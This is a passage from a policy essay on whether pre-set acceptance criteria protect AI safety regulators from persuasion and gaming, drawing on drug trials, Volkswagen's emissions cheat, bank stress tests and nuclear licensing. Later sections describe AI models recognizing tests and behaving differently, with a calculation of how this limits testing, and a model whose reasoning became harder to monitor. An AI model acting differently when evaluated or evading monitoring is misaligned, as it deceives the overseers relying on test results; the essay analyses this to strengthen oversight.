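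Companies are not yet overwhelming regulators with evidence, at least in the public record. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, extracted the citations from 2,664 public comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI. Among comments of the same length, those from businesses contained less evidence than the others. Universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more research and more law. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone let industry control regulators through information.

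That finding covers only part of the advice regulators receive. In the EPA study, informal contacts before the proposal outnumbered comments after it by more than two to one. Someone who has already met the drafters many times may not need to cite much in a public letter. Citations also measure what commenters supplied, not whom the regulators believed.

### An endpoint that drug companies helped to choose

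The heart drugs in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial had passed an earlier test whose endpoint their makers had helped to choose. In *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, Leefmann (2021) retells this history from research by the philosopher Bennett Holman and assumes that Holman's account is correct.

The FDA had to decide whether the companies' trials should count deaths or extra heartbeats, which were cheaper to count. The agency and the companies organized a conference of experts to settle the question. Joel Morganroth, a cardiologist with support from several drug companies, led the panel. Most speakers favored counting extra heartbeats. Critics asked several times to discuss whether suppressing extra beats saved lives, but Morganroth prevented the discussion. The FDA accepted the cheaper endpoint, although some of its people acknowledged that fewer extra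 beats did not guarantee a benefit to patients.

The drugs suppressed extra heartbeats, so the companies had no failed result to explain away. In the later trial, which measured deaths, 56 of 730 patients on two of the drugs died, compared with 22 of 725 on a placebo. Leefmann calls the episode "manufactured certainty" because the conference gave the impression that experts agreed when they did not.

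This case supports the displacement argument better than any other here. The decisive persuasion happened before the trials, and an honest reviewer who applied the endpoint would have approved the drugs. Still, the panel might have chosen the same endpoint without the companies' help. According to the NIH, the US government's medical research agency, a large body of research had linked extra beats to sudden death in heart attack survivors.

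Companies tend to like these endpoints, called surrogates because they stand in for the outcome that matters. In a survey, *The Use of Surrogate Endpoints in Regulating Medicines for Cardio-Renal Disease*, people from industry viewed surrogates more favorably than regulators and academic doctors did. That preference may be sincere, since surrogates can bring useful drugs to patients sooner. But surrogates are often poor substitutes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope* cites a review of 15 FDA studies that checked surrogates for cancer drugs, only one of which showed a strong correlation with survival. Kemp and Prasad (2017), in *Surrogate endpoints in oncology*, argue that the use of surrogates frequently goes beyond what regulators' own guidance supports.

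People who write criteria may be easier to persuade than reviewers. Andreoletti and Teira, who apply Kaplow's distinction between rules and standards to drug regulation, cite a study of votes at 379 FDA advisory meetings. Members with financial ties to drug companies tended to vote for the company, and the bias appeared larger when the evidence was more ambiguous. If people who write criteria behave the same way, they are vulnerable, because they choose an endpoint before anyone has run the trials.

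Andreoletti and Teira nevertheless conclude that rules are harder to game than standards, because rules leave officials less discretion. Their conclusion depends on the assumption that the condition for approval is sound. Proponents of the displacement argument reject that assumption, which was false in the case of the heart drugs.

### Is a drafter harder to persuade than a reviewer?

An applicant that argues with a reviewer after the tests knows which result it has to excuse. If the criteria are written before the tests, it has to guess which questions its next model will fail. It can't ask the drafters to ignore the kind of badly worded request that later causes its three failures, because those failures haven't happened yet.

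A company can still guess the results quite well, because it has tested its earlier models and knows which tests were easy for them. It also doesn't need to guess if it argues for general leniency, since a looser threshold helps it whatever the results are. Setting the criteria before the results are known therefore protects the drafters much better against requests for special treatment than against requests for lower standards.

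A criterion also applies to many applicants, who have different interests. If a company proposes a test that only its own models can pass, its rivals have good reason to tell the drafters, but they have to be present to do so. Large technology companies often promote standards that mirror their own internal practices because they know competitors will struggle to comply, according to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026). As Corporate Europe Observatory points out, a multinational can also help write the standards in several national committees at once.

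Competition between applicants is a reasonable defense against a test that favors one of them, but a poor one against a test that is too easy for all of them, because rivals mostly agree on how strict a criterion should be. The makers of heart drugs competed for the same patients, but more than one of them supported Morganroth. In air pollution, the people with opposed interests were those who breathed the air, and their representatives contacted the EPA less than once per rule.

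Drafting criteria allows more time than reviewing a safety case, and the effects of persuasion can weaken over time. In the debate experiments, most of the AI's effect on listeners had faded when researchers surveyed them again months later. A committee could therefore vote on each criterion twice, six months apart, although an applicant's AI could keep arguing between votes.

Writing criteria can also take years. The European Commission asked for the AI Act's standards in May 2023. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work. As of March 2026, the standards for high-risk systems were not due until the last quarter of the year, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026).

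Critics can read a draft criterion and look for loopholes, which they often can't do with a safety case. A company may redact its evidence, as Anthropic did in METR's November assessment, but a regulator can publish a criterion such as "no failures in 2,995 requests" without revealing anyone's secrets. The test questions would still have to stay secret.

The EPA's experience suggests that few critics will turn up. Agencies also don't always act on what critics write. Tran and colleagues cite an analysis of 854 US federal rules in which about two-thirds of the agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Courts are a weak check too. Wagner found in *Revisiting the Impact of Judicial Review on Agency Rulemakings* that courts had reviewed only 8% of the same 90 air pollution rules. An AI safety regulator that wanted hostile readers would probably have to pay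 for them.

### Writing the criteria before the persuaders arrive

Another reply is that the drafters could finish before the most persuasive AI systems exist. AI has already outperformed elite human debaters in text conversations, so some of this opportunity has passed, but later systems will probably be more persuasive still. Criteria completed this year would at least not be influenced by arguments that only next year's models could devise.

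But early drafters know the least about what they are regulating, and their mistakes can last. In 1967, the US Federal Trade Commission published a method for measuring the tar and nicotine in cigarette smoke. A machine took a two-second, 35-milliliter puff once a minute, according to *A proposed cigarette emissions topography protocol reflecting smokers’ natural environment use behavior*. Makers could label a cigarette "low yield" if the machine measured little tar and nicotine. But people who smoked such cigarettes took larger, longer and more frequent puffs, according to *A Comparison between Cigarette Topography from a One-Week Natural Environment Study*. The National Cancer Institute concluded in 2001 that the method did not represent how people smoke. The commission withdrew its guidance in 2008.

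Every cigarette maker could rely on that one method, and drug companies share criteria in a similar way. *Establishing a Public Resource for Acceptable Surrogate Endpoints* (Agyeman, Siegel and Leptak, 2022) describes the FDA's public table of surrogate endpoints, which the agency uses for more than 100 combinations of disease and patient group. An error in one entry can affect every company that relies on it, though the agency updates the table every six months, which limits how long an error can last.

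An invented example shows the trade-off between early and late drafting. Suppose a regulator will apply one criterion to ten unsafe systems over several years. A sound criterion stops all ten, and a bad one stops none. It may be bad because its drafters misunderstood the technology, or because an applicant persuaded them to make it too easy. Waiting reduces the first risk but increases the second, because applicants have time to learn their own results and build more persuasive AI. For simplicity, assume the two risks are independent.

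| When the drafters finish | Chance they misunderstand the technology | Chance an applicant sways them | Chance the criterion is sound | Unsafe approvals to expect, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two years before the systems exist | 40% | 5% | 57% | 4.3 |
| Just before developers train the systems | 20% | 10% | 72% | 2.8 |
| After developers have tested the systems | 10% | 40% | 54% | 4.6 |

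With these numbers, the middle date is best. If applicants' AI becomes more persuasive, the best date moves earlier. For example, if the chance of swaying the drafters at the middle date rises from 10% to 30%, the criterion is sound only 56% of the time, and the regulator does slightly better by writing it two years ahead, even though it knows less then.

The example also shows the danger of relying on a single criterion. Suppose another regulator fixes nothing in advance, and applicants with unsafe systems persuade it 30% of the time. It should expect to approve three of the ten unsafe systems, about the same as the 2.8 in the best row of the table. But if the cases are independent, its chance of approving all ten is only about 6 in a million (0.3¹⁰). The regulator with the criterion has a 28% chance of approving all ten, because it either stops every unsafe system or lets every one through.

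Real cases would not be independent, because an AI that found an argument that worked on this regulator would use it again. The chance of approving all ten would therefore be much higher than 6 in a million. Even so, a shared criterion replaces many separate mistakes with one that affects every case. The regulator can spend the effort of ten reviews on getting one text right, but the applicants will also put in more effort, because success at this stage helps them in every later case.

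A regulator can write its commitment in stages, because some parts depend very little on how the next model works. It could decide years ahead how often a chatbot may give dangerous help, that an outside laboratory will run the tests, and that ambiguous results will count against the applicant. The test questions require much more technical knowledge, so the regulator could leave those until just before training. If an applicant then persuaded it to accept easy questions, an outside laboratory would still run the tests and ambiguous results would still count against the applicant.

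### Terms that companies still set themselves

In Europe, companies still make many of these decisions without having to persuade any drafter. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that the office has little power over the definitions it uses to enforce them. The voluntary code of practice requires companies to justify some of their criteria, such as those for accepting a level of risk, but it leaves room to decide what counts as adequate justification.

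Martino Lena's first example is OpenAI's tests of what its model GPT-6 Astra can do. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, so a refusal during a test might mean either that the model could not do the task or that it would not. OpenAI counted refusals as successes, assuming that the model had the dangerous ability. That was the cautious choice, and OpenAI disclosed it, but the document did not identify it as a choice between two kinds of error. Another company could count refusals as failures and report a result that looks much safer.

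The same document reported that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. OpenAI released the model anyway, treated its underlying alignment as the main safeguard, and said it would not accept any further loss of monitorability. More testing can't show how much loss is acceptable, because that depends on how much risk people are willing to take.

Martino Lena doubts that regulators can solve this by setting fixed safety standards, which may be the wrong goal when the technology changes so fast. Lena proposes instead that the regulator keep a public list of the points at which developers make such judgment calls. Companies would have to explain what they decided at each point, and the regulator could compare their explanations.

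That disclosure would be very useful to people who write criteria, because they can't settle a choice in advance if they haven't noticed it. But disclosure alone still lets the company make the decision and give a persuasive reason for it. For the refusals, one sentence in the criteria would be enough, and OpenAI's own rule would be a sensible default. The loss of monitoring is harder to address because there is no agreed way to measure it, and Martino Lena's doubts about fixed standards are more convincing there.

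### Where the argument can start again

An applicant can still argue after the criteria are written, because someone has to decide whether a result meets them, for instance whether a chatbot's answer was "usable help". The less the criteria specify, the more this decision resembles an ordinary review. *Regulating AI Agents* concludes that both the EU's standards for high-risk AI and its code of practice leave companies considerable discretion in how they comply. If the applicant interprets the criteria first, the reviewer starts with an argument the applicant has framed.

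An applicant may also ask for an exception to the criteria. Andreoletti and Teira use the example of a bar that bans dogs, a rule that keeps out a well-behaved guide dog and lets in a bear. Some developers will have as good a case for an exception as the guide dog's owner, but a persuasive AI could make a weak case sound equally strong. Applicants also have no reason to point out where the criteria are too lax, just as the bear's owner has no reason to mention that the rule overlooked bears. A regulator that grants only the exceptions people ask for will therefore become more lenient over time, even if each decision is reasonable.

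Applicants can also try to have the criteria amended. About 70% of the air pollution rules changed after the EPA issued them, and those rules changed more than four times on average. Petitions or lawsuits followed 22% of the rules, and industry filed twice as many as public interest groups. Some of the revisions must have been improvements, and the figures don't show how many industry obtained. But a company that loses the argument over a criterion can usually expect another chance to change it.

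### How much moves, and how much disappears?

Suppose there are ten reasonable ways to test whether a chatbot gives dangerous help, and an unsafe chatbot has a 30% chance of passing each one, independently of the others. Without fixed criteria, the company can run all ten tests and persuade the reviewer that one the chatbot passed is the right test. The company succeeds 97% of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰). If the drafters choose one test in advance without influence from the company, the chatbot passes 30% of the time.

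Now suppose the company can advise the drafters. It knows from earlier models that its chatbots do unusually well on one of the ten tests, passing it 60% of the time, so it persuades the drafters to choose that one. As the displacement argument predicts, persuasion has moved to the drafting stage, where it doubles the company's chance of success from 30% to 60%. But persuasion at the review raised that chance to 97%, so its effect has fallen from 67 percentage points to 30.

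The proportion depends on how well the company can predict its own results. A company that could predict them perfectly would lose nothing. This is another reason to fix the criteria before training and to keep the test questions secret.

Prediction stops mattering if the company can persuade the drafters to adopt a test that almost any chatbot passes, whether or not it is safe. The fixed criterion is then worse than open review, because every later applicant gets the same easy test and the reviewer must accept the result. The makers of the heart drugs got an endpoint roughly like this.

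## Can an unsafe system meet criteria that were published in advance?

A reviewer who may not look beyond the criteria can be satisfied without any further persuasion, as the FDA was with the heart drugs. Meeting the letter of a criterion without having the property it was meant to show is called gaming, and it can happen in three ways:

- The criterion measures the wrong thing, as the count of extra heartbeats did. The applicant may be entirely honest.
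- The applicant optimizes for the test, so the system improves on whatever the test covers and much less on everything else.
- The system behaves differently when someone tests it, so the results are accurate but say little about ordinary use.

All three have happened with car emissions, which researchers have measured both in the laboratory and on the road for more than twenty years.

### Cleaner in the laboratory than on the road

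Until 2017, the European Union (EU) measured the carbon dioxide emissions of new cars with a fixed laboratory test, the New European Driving Cycle, which it had last amended in the 1990s. In 2009, the EU set limits on each carmaker's average laboratory figure, with penalties for exceeding them. *From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019) compared the official figures with estimates based on the fuel use that drivers recorded on a German website.

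| Year | Official emissions (grams per km) | Estimated emissions on the road | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 170 | 182 | 7% |
| 2005 | 163 | 182 | 12% |
| 2009 | 146 | 172 | 18% |
| 2013 | 127 | 166 | 31% |
| 2017 | 119 | 163 | 37% |

Data from 15 sources, covering about 1.3 million cars in eight countries, show a similar rise, from 8% to 39%. Carmakers met the 2015 target of 130 grams two years early, but in 2017 the average new car still emitted far more than that on the road. Official emissions had fallen by 51 grams since 2001, while real emissions had fallen by 19.

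Tietge and colleagues cite studies that attribute most of the growth to optimization for the test and to loopholes in its rules. This is the kind of hidden effort that Martinez-Gorricho and Oyarzun model. The gap also tended to jump when carmakers released a new or redesigned car. Other causes were more innocent, such as air conditioning, which nearly all new cars now have but which is off during the test. The falling official figure also makes any fixed difference larger in percentage terms, but that explains little of the growth, because the 12-gram difference of 2001 would have been only 10% of the official figure in 2017.

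The timing suggests that the limits made the gaming worse. By the same estimates, the gap grew by about 1.2 percentage points a year from 2001 to 2008 and about 3 points a year from 2008 to 2015. Then it leveled off, possibly because carmakers had met one target and the next was years away, though they may also have run out of loopholes.

Even so, the limits may have done some good. On-road emissions fell by 4 grams in the seven years before 2008 and by 14 grams in the seven years after, although fuel prices and taxes may have contributed. A criterion can be better than none even if it is gamed, as long as people don't mistake the official figure for the real one.

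### A better test also goes stale

In September 2017, the EU began to replace the old test with a more realistic one. Dornoff, Valverde Morales and Tietge (2024) found in *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* that among cars registered in 2018, the gap was 7.7% under the new test and 32.7% under the old one. By 2022, the gap under the new test had grown to 14.1%.

A later report with the same main title, *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026), used readings from fuel meters built into about 8 million cars. For cars with combustion engines, including ordinary hybrids, the gap was 18% in 2021 and 19% in 2023. Drivers' own records showed a smaller gap of 11% to 12%, which was also rising.

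Plug-in hybrids did much worse. Their real emissions were about 3.7 times the official figure in 2021 and 5 times in 2023, mainly because the test assumes that people drive them on electricity more than they do. A carmaker can benefit from that mistake without optimizing anything. Among all cars that burned fuel, official emissions fell by 16% between 2018 and 2023, while estimated real emissions fell by 1%.

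### Volkswagen

Volkswagen engineers began work on a diesel engine for the United States in 2006, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. They realized that they could not meet the new limit on nitrogen oxides and still attract enough buyers. Rather than just optimize for the test, they wrote software that recognized the published test routines. The cars met the limit during a test but emitted up to 40 times the limit on the road. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of them in the US, beginning with the 2009 model year.

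The standard test could not expose the fraud, because the cars passed it. Suspicion arose when researchers at West Virginia University measured emissions on the road and published the results in March 2014. Volkswagen employees then spent more than 18 months giving regulators data and presentations that blamed innocent technical faults. The company admitted the truth in September 2015, after regulators demanded an explanation, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*.

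US law prohibits such software, so regulators could act on the road measurements even though the cars had passed. A reviewer who had promised to consider only the laboratory result would have had to keep approving the cars. Acceptance criteria therefore need a clause rejecting any system that behaves worse in use than in tests, no matter who finds the evidence.

### The same problems in AI tests

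AI tests may not resemble real use either. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful requests with 9,089 messages from real chatbot users. The test requests were more than three times as similar to one another as to the users' messages. They may still be good tests, because most users are not trying to do harm and the requests may well resemble those of real attackers. This is hard to check without a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none.

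A mismatch of this kind can let an unsafe system pass even a large test. Suppose a chatbot gives usable help with every weapons request of one type. Such requests make up 1 in 10,000 in the laboratory's pool but 1 in 20 of those that real users send. The chatbot then has a 74% chance of passing all 2,995 tests (0.9999²⁹⁹⁵), although its failure rate in use is 5%, or 50 times the limit.

Fixed AI tests also saturate quickly, meaning nearly all new models score close to the maximum and the test no longer distinguishes between them. Kaur considers this an inevitable result of publishing test sets. A high score may mean that models have become safer, or only that they have learned to refuse the kinds of wording in the test.

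Research in 2025 and 2026 also found that AI models sometimes recognize when they are being tested, and that some of them then behave differently. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to make its cars do this, but an AI developer may not have intended the behavior or even know about it, so an honest applicant can submit a misleading result.

Recognition also limits what more testing can achieve. Suppose a testing campaign exposes an unsafe model 90% of the time and wrongly flags a safe one 10% of the time, figures that Kaur uses as an illustration. A clean result makes the odds that the model is unsafe nine times smaller. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that an unsafe model would recognize every such campaign and behave like a safe one throughout. After *n* clean campaigns, the original odds are multiplied by

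0.5 + 0.5 × (1/9)ⁿ

which never falls below one half. The table starts from even odds.

| Clean campaigns | Chance the model is unsafe, if it can't recognize tests | Chance the model is unsafe, if it may recognize them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 10% | 36% |
| 2 | 1.2% | 34% |
| 5 | 0.002% | 33% |

A reviewer who needs odds of 1 in 100 would never reach them, however many campaigns the laboratory ran. Planting faults in a copy of the model doesn't fully solve this. Kaur warns that the copy may react to tests differently from the real model, which would make the method look better than it is.

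### Keeping the questions secret

Kaur recommends that independent bodies restrict access to test questions. A developer can't prepare for questions it has never seen, and these bodies can compare a model's scores on secret and public questions of the same difficulty. If the model does much better on the public ones, its developer has probably optimized for them.

Keeping the test questions secret prevents outside critics from looking for badly worded or unrepresentative ones, so everyone has to trust the body that keeps them. The questions also become less secret each time someone uses them, so the body has to keep writing new ones that are equally hard. Secrecy doesn't fix a test that measures the wrong thing, and a model may still recognize an unfamiliar question as a test.

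### Sealing the criteria

A regulator could go further and keep the criteria themselves secret until the applicant submits its safety case. The applicant would then need proof that the regulator had not rewritten them after reading it. A cryptographic commitment provides this proof in four steps:

1. The regulator writes the criteria in a file and adds a long random number.
2. It runs the file through a hash function, a public procedure that turns any file into a short string of characters called a digest. Changing a single comma produces a completely different digest.
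3. It publishes the digest, with the date, and keeps the file secret.
4. After the applicant submits its safety case, the regulator publishes the file. Anyone can recompute the digest and check that it matches.

Without the random number, a developer could work out the criteria by computing the digests of likely ones, such as "no failures" and "one failure", until one matched. To cheat, the regulator would need two different files with the same digest. For a well-designed function with 256-bit digests, a general search for such a pair takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts (roughly 3 followed by 38 zeros), far more than any computer could make.

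The regulator could still seal several versions and later open the one it preferred. To prevent this, it would have to enter exactly one digest for each review in a public register. The proof also shows only that the text is unchanged, not that it is good or was kept secret. *ERC-8412*, a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, uses a digest to show that acceptance criteria predate the evidence, but it is meant to freeze the criteria, not hide them.

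If the criteria are sealed, a developer can't make its system safer in order to meet them, and critics can't search them for loopholes. Sealing a list of test questions may be worthwhile, but sealing the threshold gains little, because a developer that knows the limit is 1 in 1,000 still has to get below it.

### Drawing questions from a published pool

A third possibility is to publish a very large pool of questions and draw some at random after the applicant submits its system. Critics can read the whole pool, and a public lottery can show that nobody picked the questions to suit an applicant.

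Suppose the pool contains 100,000 requests and the chatbot fails 1,000 of them. If its developer corrects only 900 of these failures, the chatbot has only a 5% chance of passing a random draw of 2,995 requests. The developer therefore has to prepare the chatbot for nearly the whole pool. A human student would have to learn the subject to do that, but an AI developer can train a model on all 100,000 requests, after which the chatbot may pass every possible draw and still fail 1% of new requests. A published pool works well only if it covers real use so thoroughly that a system that handles all of it is safe.

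### Checking the system in use

Fuel meters revealed the mistake about plug-in hybrids, which none of these arrangements would have done. New cars in the EU have had to carry the meters since 2021, and the European Commission must use the readings to make sure that official figures stay representative, according to the European Environment Agency. The Commission must also consider adjusting each carmaker's official average for its real emissions from 2030, though Díaz and colleagues think the adjustments could start in 2027.

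The equivalent for a chatbot would be a limited release, during which an outside laboratory examined a random sample of real conversations. This addresses all three forms of gaming, because a system can't easily behave well only in tests if any conversation might be checked. But sampling is slow to find rare failures, and the first failure may have done great harm by the time it is found. For catastrophic risks, sampling can add to testing before release but can't replace it.

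### What secrecy costs: the bank stress tests

Each year, the US Federal Reserve estimates whether large banks could keep lending through a hypothetical severe recession. The result affects how much capital each bank must hold to absorb losses. The banks had long wanted to know more about the models behind these estimates, and in December 2024 trade groups representing JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs and others sued for more transparency and a say in the process.

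In October 2025, the Federal Reserve Board (2025) asked for public comment on its stress test models and on the hypothetical recession for the next test. It adopted lasting changes by a vote of 6 to 1 on September 30, 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). According to a Chinese-language report by 鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, the Fed will invite comments every year on its recession scenarios and on major changes to its models, and from 2028 it will average each bank's results over two years. The Fed expects the changes to roughly halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without much effect on their overall level.

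The arguments for disclosure are fairness and predictability. A bank can't point out an error in a model it hasn't seen. The Fed is asking how its model of non-interest income could better reflect the different ways banks earn money. Unpredictable requirements also make planning difficult, since a bank may have to hold spare capital in case next year's result is worse. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, expects disclosure to make the test fairer and more effective (Hintze, 2026, *Fed's Stress-Test Transparency Proposals Seen as 'Step in the Right Direction'*).

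Michael Barr, the governor who voted against the changes, warned that they would significantly weaken the test and make banks less resilient. The car figures make this plausible, because a bank that can study the models can look for loans that are riskier in reality than in the test. If many banks find the same loans, they will all be exposed to the same losses. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official, considers the test increasingly hollow. He thinks the Fed should stop using it to set capital requirements and instead use it flexibly to find weaknesses, which would give supervisors the discretion that fixed criteria are meant to remove. All the large banks passed the 2026 test, which could mean that they are sound or that the test is too easy. It is too soon to tell whether disclosure will change how banks behave.

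An AI regulator can give applicants most of the predictability the banks wanted without publishing the whole test. An applicant needs to know the claim it has to prove, the threshold, the grading key and what happens if it fails, but it can build a safe system without seeing the questions. The regulator could publish a digest of the question list before testing and the full list afterward. The applicant could then confirm that nobody had changed the questions to its disadvantage, and critics could look for bad questions before the laboratory wrote the next set.

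## What should happen when the criteria turn out to be wrong?

A mistake in the acceptance criteria affects every decision until someone corrects it, and some mistakes come to light only after the regulator has fixed the criteria. In August 2011, five months after the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, Blue Ridge Environmental Defense League's *Contention Regarding NEPA Requirement to Address Safety and Environmental Implications* (2011) asked the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to consider the accident's lessons before it licensed two new reactors in Georgia. The filing presented a task force's report on Fukushima as new and significant information. A regulator whose criteria could never change would have to refuse every request like this, however serious the danger, and keep using an old test after someone had invented a better one.

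But if the criteria can change, an applicant that misses a threshold can argue that the threshold was wrong, rather than that its result is good enough. Some thresholds are wrong, so a reviewer has to examine the argument.

### Arguments that can block approval but not grant it

One option is to make meeting all the criteria necessary for approval but not sufficient. The reviewer can then reject a system that met every criterion if new evidence warrants it, as the FDA did with the drug in the ANCHOR trial, but can't approve a system that missed one, however persuasive the argument. A post on a statistics blog, *preregistration is a floor not a ceiling* (2024), similarly advises researchers to do everything they planned and then whatever else they want. However, researchers may use the extra analyses to support new claims, while a safety reviewer could use them only to reject a system.

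Under one-way binding, reviewers will reject some safe systems because a criterion was faulty. Suppose 100 systems miss a criterion. One reviewer rejects them all. Another listens to the applicants' explanations and approves 80% of the safe systems and 40% of the unsafe ones. Rejecting a safe system counts as 1 unit of loss, and approving an unsafe one counts as either 10 or 100.

| Safe systems among the 100 | Cost of rejecting all | Cost of listening, if an unsafe approval costs 10 | Cost of listening, if an unsafe approval costs 100 |
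|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 210 | 2,010 |
| 90 | 90 | 58 | 418 |
| 98 | 98 | 28 | 100 |
| 99 | 99 | 24 | 60 |

If the harm from an unsafe approval is set at 10, listening is the better policy only if at least about 83 of the 100 systems are safe. If the harm is set at 100, about 98 have to be safe. One-way binding therefore does more harm than good only when a criterion is so bad that nearly everything it rejects is safe. A regulator that discovers this should correct the criterion for everyone, because excusing applicants one at a time favors those who argue best.

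The strongest argument against one-way binding is that some persuaders want a system to be rejected. A company could use a persuasive AI to raise doubts about a rival's system. Suppose that 5 of every 1,000 systems that meet the criteria are unsafe, and that approving an unsafe system does 100 times as much harm as stopping a safe one. If late objections stop 3 of the unsafe systems and 50 safe ones, they prevent six times as much harm as they cause. If rivals' AI raises the number of safe systems stopped to 400, the objections cause more harm than they prevent. The reviewer can reduce this risk by requiring every objection to rest on a test that an outside laboratory can repeat, and by delaying approval only until the laboratory has repeated it.

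One-way binding also makes the criteria stricter over time, because a regulator can add requirements after each scare but can't remove any. Eventually, the regulator will need a way to loosen the criteria.

### Who may loosen a criterion, and when?

A regulator could leave this decision to a separate body that takes no part in reviews. Its members would judge the proposed criterion without being told which applicant needed it or what that applicant had scored. However, the applicant could try to persuade this body too, and its members would probably depend on the same experts as the people who wrote the criteria. It would also be hard to hide the applicant's identity if only a few companies build such systems and one of them has just failed.

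A waiting period between a proposal to change a criterion and the vote on it would give critics time to respond and the effects of persuasion time to fade. But in the meantime, the reviewer would have to keep rejecting safe systems that fail the faulty criterion. A waiting period makes sense only for proposals to loosen criteria, because the reviewer may have to tighten them at once in response to a newly discovered danger.

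If changes to the criteria applied only to later applicants, a company could not get the system under review approved by arguing against a criterion. Such a rule would have blocked Anthropic's late change to its security requirement before the release of Claude Opus 4. But a company that releases a new model every few months loses little by waiting, so it would still argue for a looser criterion for its next model. The rule is also hard on an applicant that proves a criterion wrong but is still rejected under it. Applying the rule when a criterion is tightened would be dangerous, because it would let through the system in which someone first found the danger.

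Expiry dates force drafters to review criteria they might otherwise neglect. An expiry date would have made the Federal Trade Commission defend, every few years, its outdated method for measuring tar in cigarette smoke. However, each renewal also gives applicants another chance to persuade the drafters, on a date they know well in advance. If the drafters miss the deadline, the regulator should keep the old criterion in force until they agree on a new one, because applicants would gain by prolonging the argument if the criterion simply lapsed.

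### The wall at Vogtle

Vogtle Units 3 and 4, two reactors in Georgia, show how amendments work in practice. Under the federal rules known as Part 52, a company gets a single license to build and run a reactor. The license lists the inspections, tests and analyses the company must carry out and the acceptance criteria the results must meet. The NRC issued the Vogtle licenses in February 2012, years before anyone could inspect the finished reactors. The eCFR rule *Operation under a combined license* forbids a company to run a reactor until the NRC finds that the criteria are met.

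The design features that matter most for safety are the hardest to change. To change one, the company needs both a license amendment and an exemption from the certified design. The NRC can grant the exemption only if it finds that special circumstances exist and that the public will still be adequately protected.

One criterion for Unit 3 required a gap of at least 3 inches between the auxiliary building, which houses safety systems, and the adjacent annex building, so that their walls would not strike each other in an earthquake. The original minimum was 4 inches, but NRC staff had approved a reduction in 2018. After the walls were up, the company discovered a bulge that left a gap of only 2 3/16 inches. In February 2020, it asked the NRC to lower the requirement at that spot to 2 1/16 inches, according to NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (2020).

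The company had a reasonable argument. The license also required at least 1 inch to remain between the walls during the earthquake the plant was designed for. The company did not ask to change this requirement, and computer models indicated that more than 1 inch would remain. But it made the argument after measuring the wall, and it proposed a limit an eighth of an inch below the measurement.

The Blue Ridge Environmental Defense League asked for a hearing, arguing that the reactor's foundation was sinking. A board of three NRC judges accepted that the group's members lived close enough to have a stake, but ruled that the group had not raised an issue that qualified for a hearing. The board announced its ruling on August 10, 2020, six days after NRC staff had issued the amendment. The group's representative protested that the board had dismissed the case even though it agreed that the group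 had been denied documents it was entitled to see (Blue Ridge Environmental Defense League, 2020). The NRC found that the exemption posed "no undue risk to public health and safety" (Federal Register, 2021), and it may well have been right.

Some of the proposed designs would have made little difference here. Nearly six months passed between the request and the amendment, which amounted to a waiting period. A separate body reviewed the amendment, but only after an outsider complained, and it decided too late to prevent anything. Applying changes only to later plants would have made a difference, because the company would have had to rebuild part of a wall that was 13/16 of an inch out of place. A regulator that believed the wall was safe would find it very hard to insist on that.

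In 2016, NRC judges had refused a hearing on another Vogtle amendment, which the company sought because four wall modules did not comply with the thickness limits in the license. The company requested 195 license amendments for the two reactors in total, according to NRC's *10 CFR Part 52 Construction Lessons Learned Report* (2024), though not all of them concerned acceptance criteria. Nist and Lopez-Santiago (2024), in *10 CFR Part 52 Construction Lessons-Learned Report*, note with approval that staff almost always finished reviewing these requests by the date the company had asked for. They also found that some criteria were too restrictive or used undefined terms, and they recommend clear criteria with "appropriate flexibility" for future plants.

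The industry wants amendments to be easier still. The Nuclear Energy Institute (2022), its trade group, proposed that builders be allowed to make a change at their own risk before the NRC approves it, since a plant without fuel poses no radiological danger. That is true, but the NRC would then more often have to rule on changes that had already been built.

The criteria did have some effect. In June 2022, NRC inspectors cited the company for cables that were less than the required inch apart. Nuclear Engineering International reported on faults in the structures that carry safety-related cables. The company had to correct these faults before the plant could operate.

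Part 52 is almost the reverse of one-way binding. Arguments could loosen the Vogtle criteria during construction, but they could hardly stop a plant that met them. Anyone who wants a hearing before a plant starts up has to show that it has missed a criterion, or will miss one, and that the consequences would leave the public without adequate protection. Someone who discovers a danger that the criteria don't cover has to petition the NRC to change the license instead, and even if the petition succeeds, the plant can operate unless the NRC makes its order effective immediately. The rules are meant to spare the owners of finished plants unnecessary delay. At Vogtle, the NRC gave permission to operate about a week after the company notified it that all the criteria had been met.

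### When a departure makes a test stronger

Scientists face a similar choice when a preregistered study runs into an unexpected problem. As *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* points out, a strict reading of preregistration can lock researchers into a faulty plan. Lakens (2024), in *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration*, argues that departures should be judged by their effect on the severity of the test, meaning how likely a false claim would be to fail it. Some departures reduce severity and others increase it. Lakens discusses five situations in which researchers may need to depart from a plan:

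- Something unforeseen happens.
- The plan contains an error.
- The plan leaves out necessary information.
- The data violate an assumption that nobody had tested.
- A background hypothesis on which the test relied turns out to be false.

Suppose a network fault cuts off 40 of the 2,995 answers in the chatbot test, and the laboratory departs from the plan by replacing all 40 requests before anyone has graded an answer. The test is as severe as before, and a chatbot that fails 2 requests in 1,000 still has only a 0.25% chance of passing.

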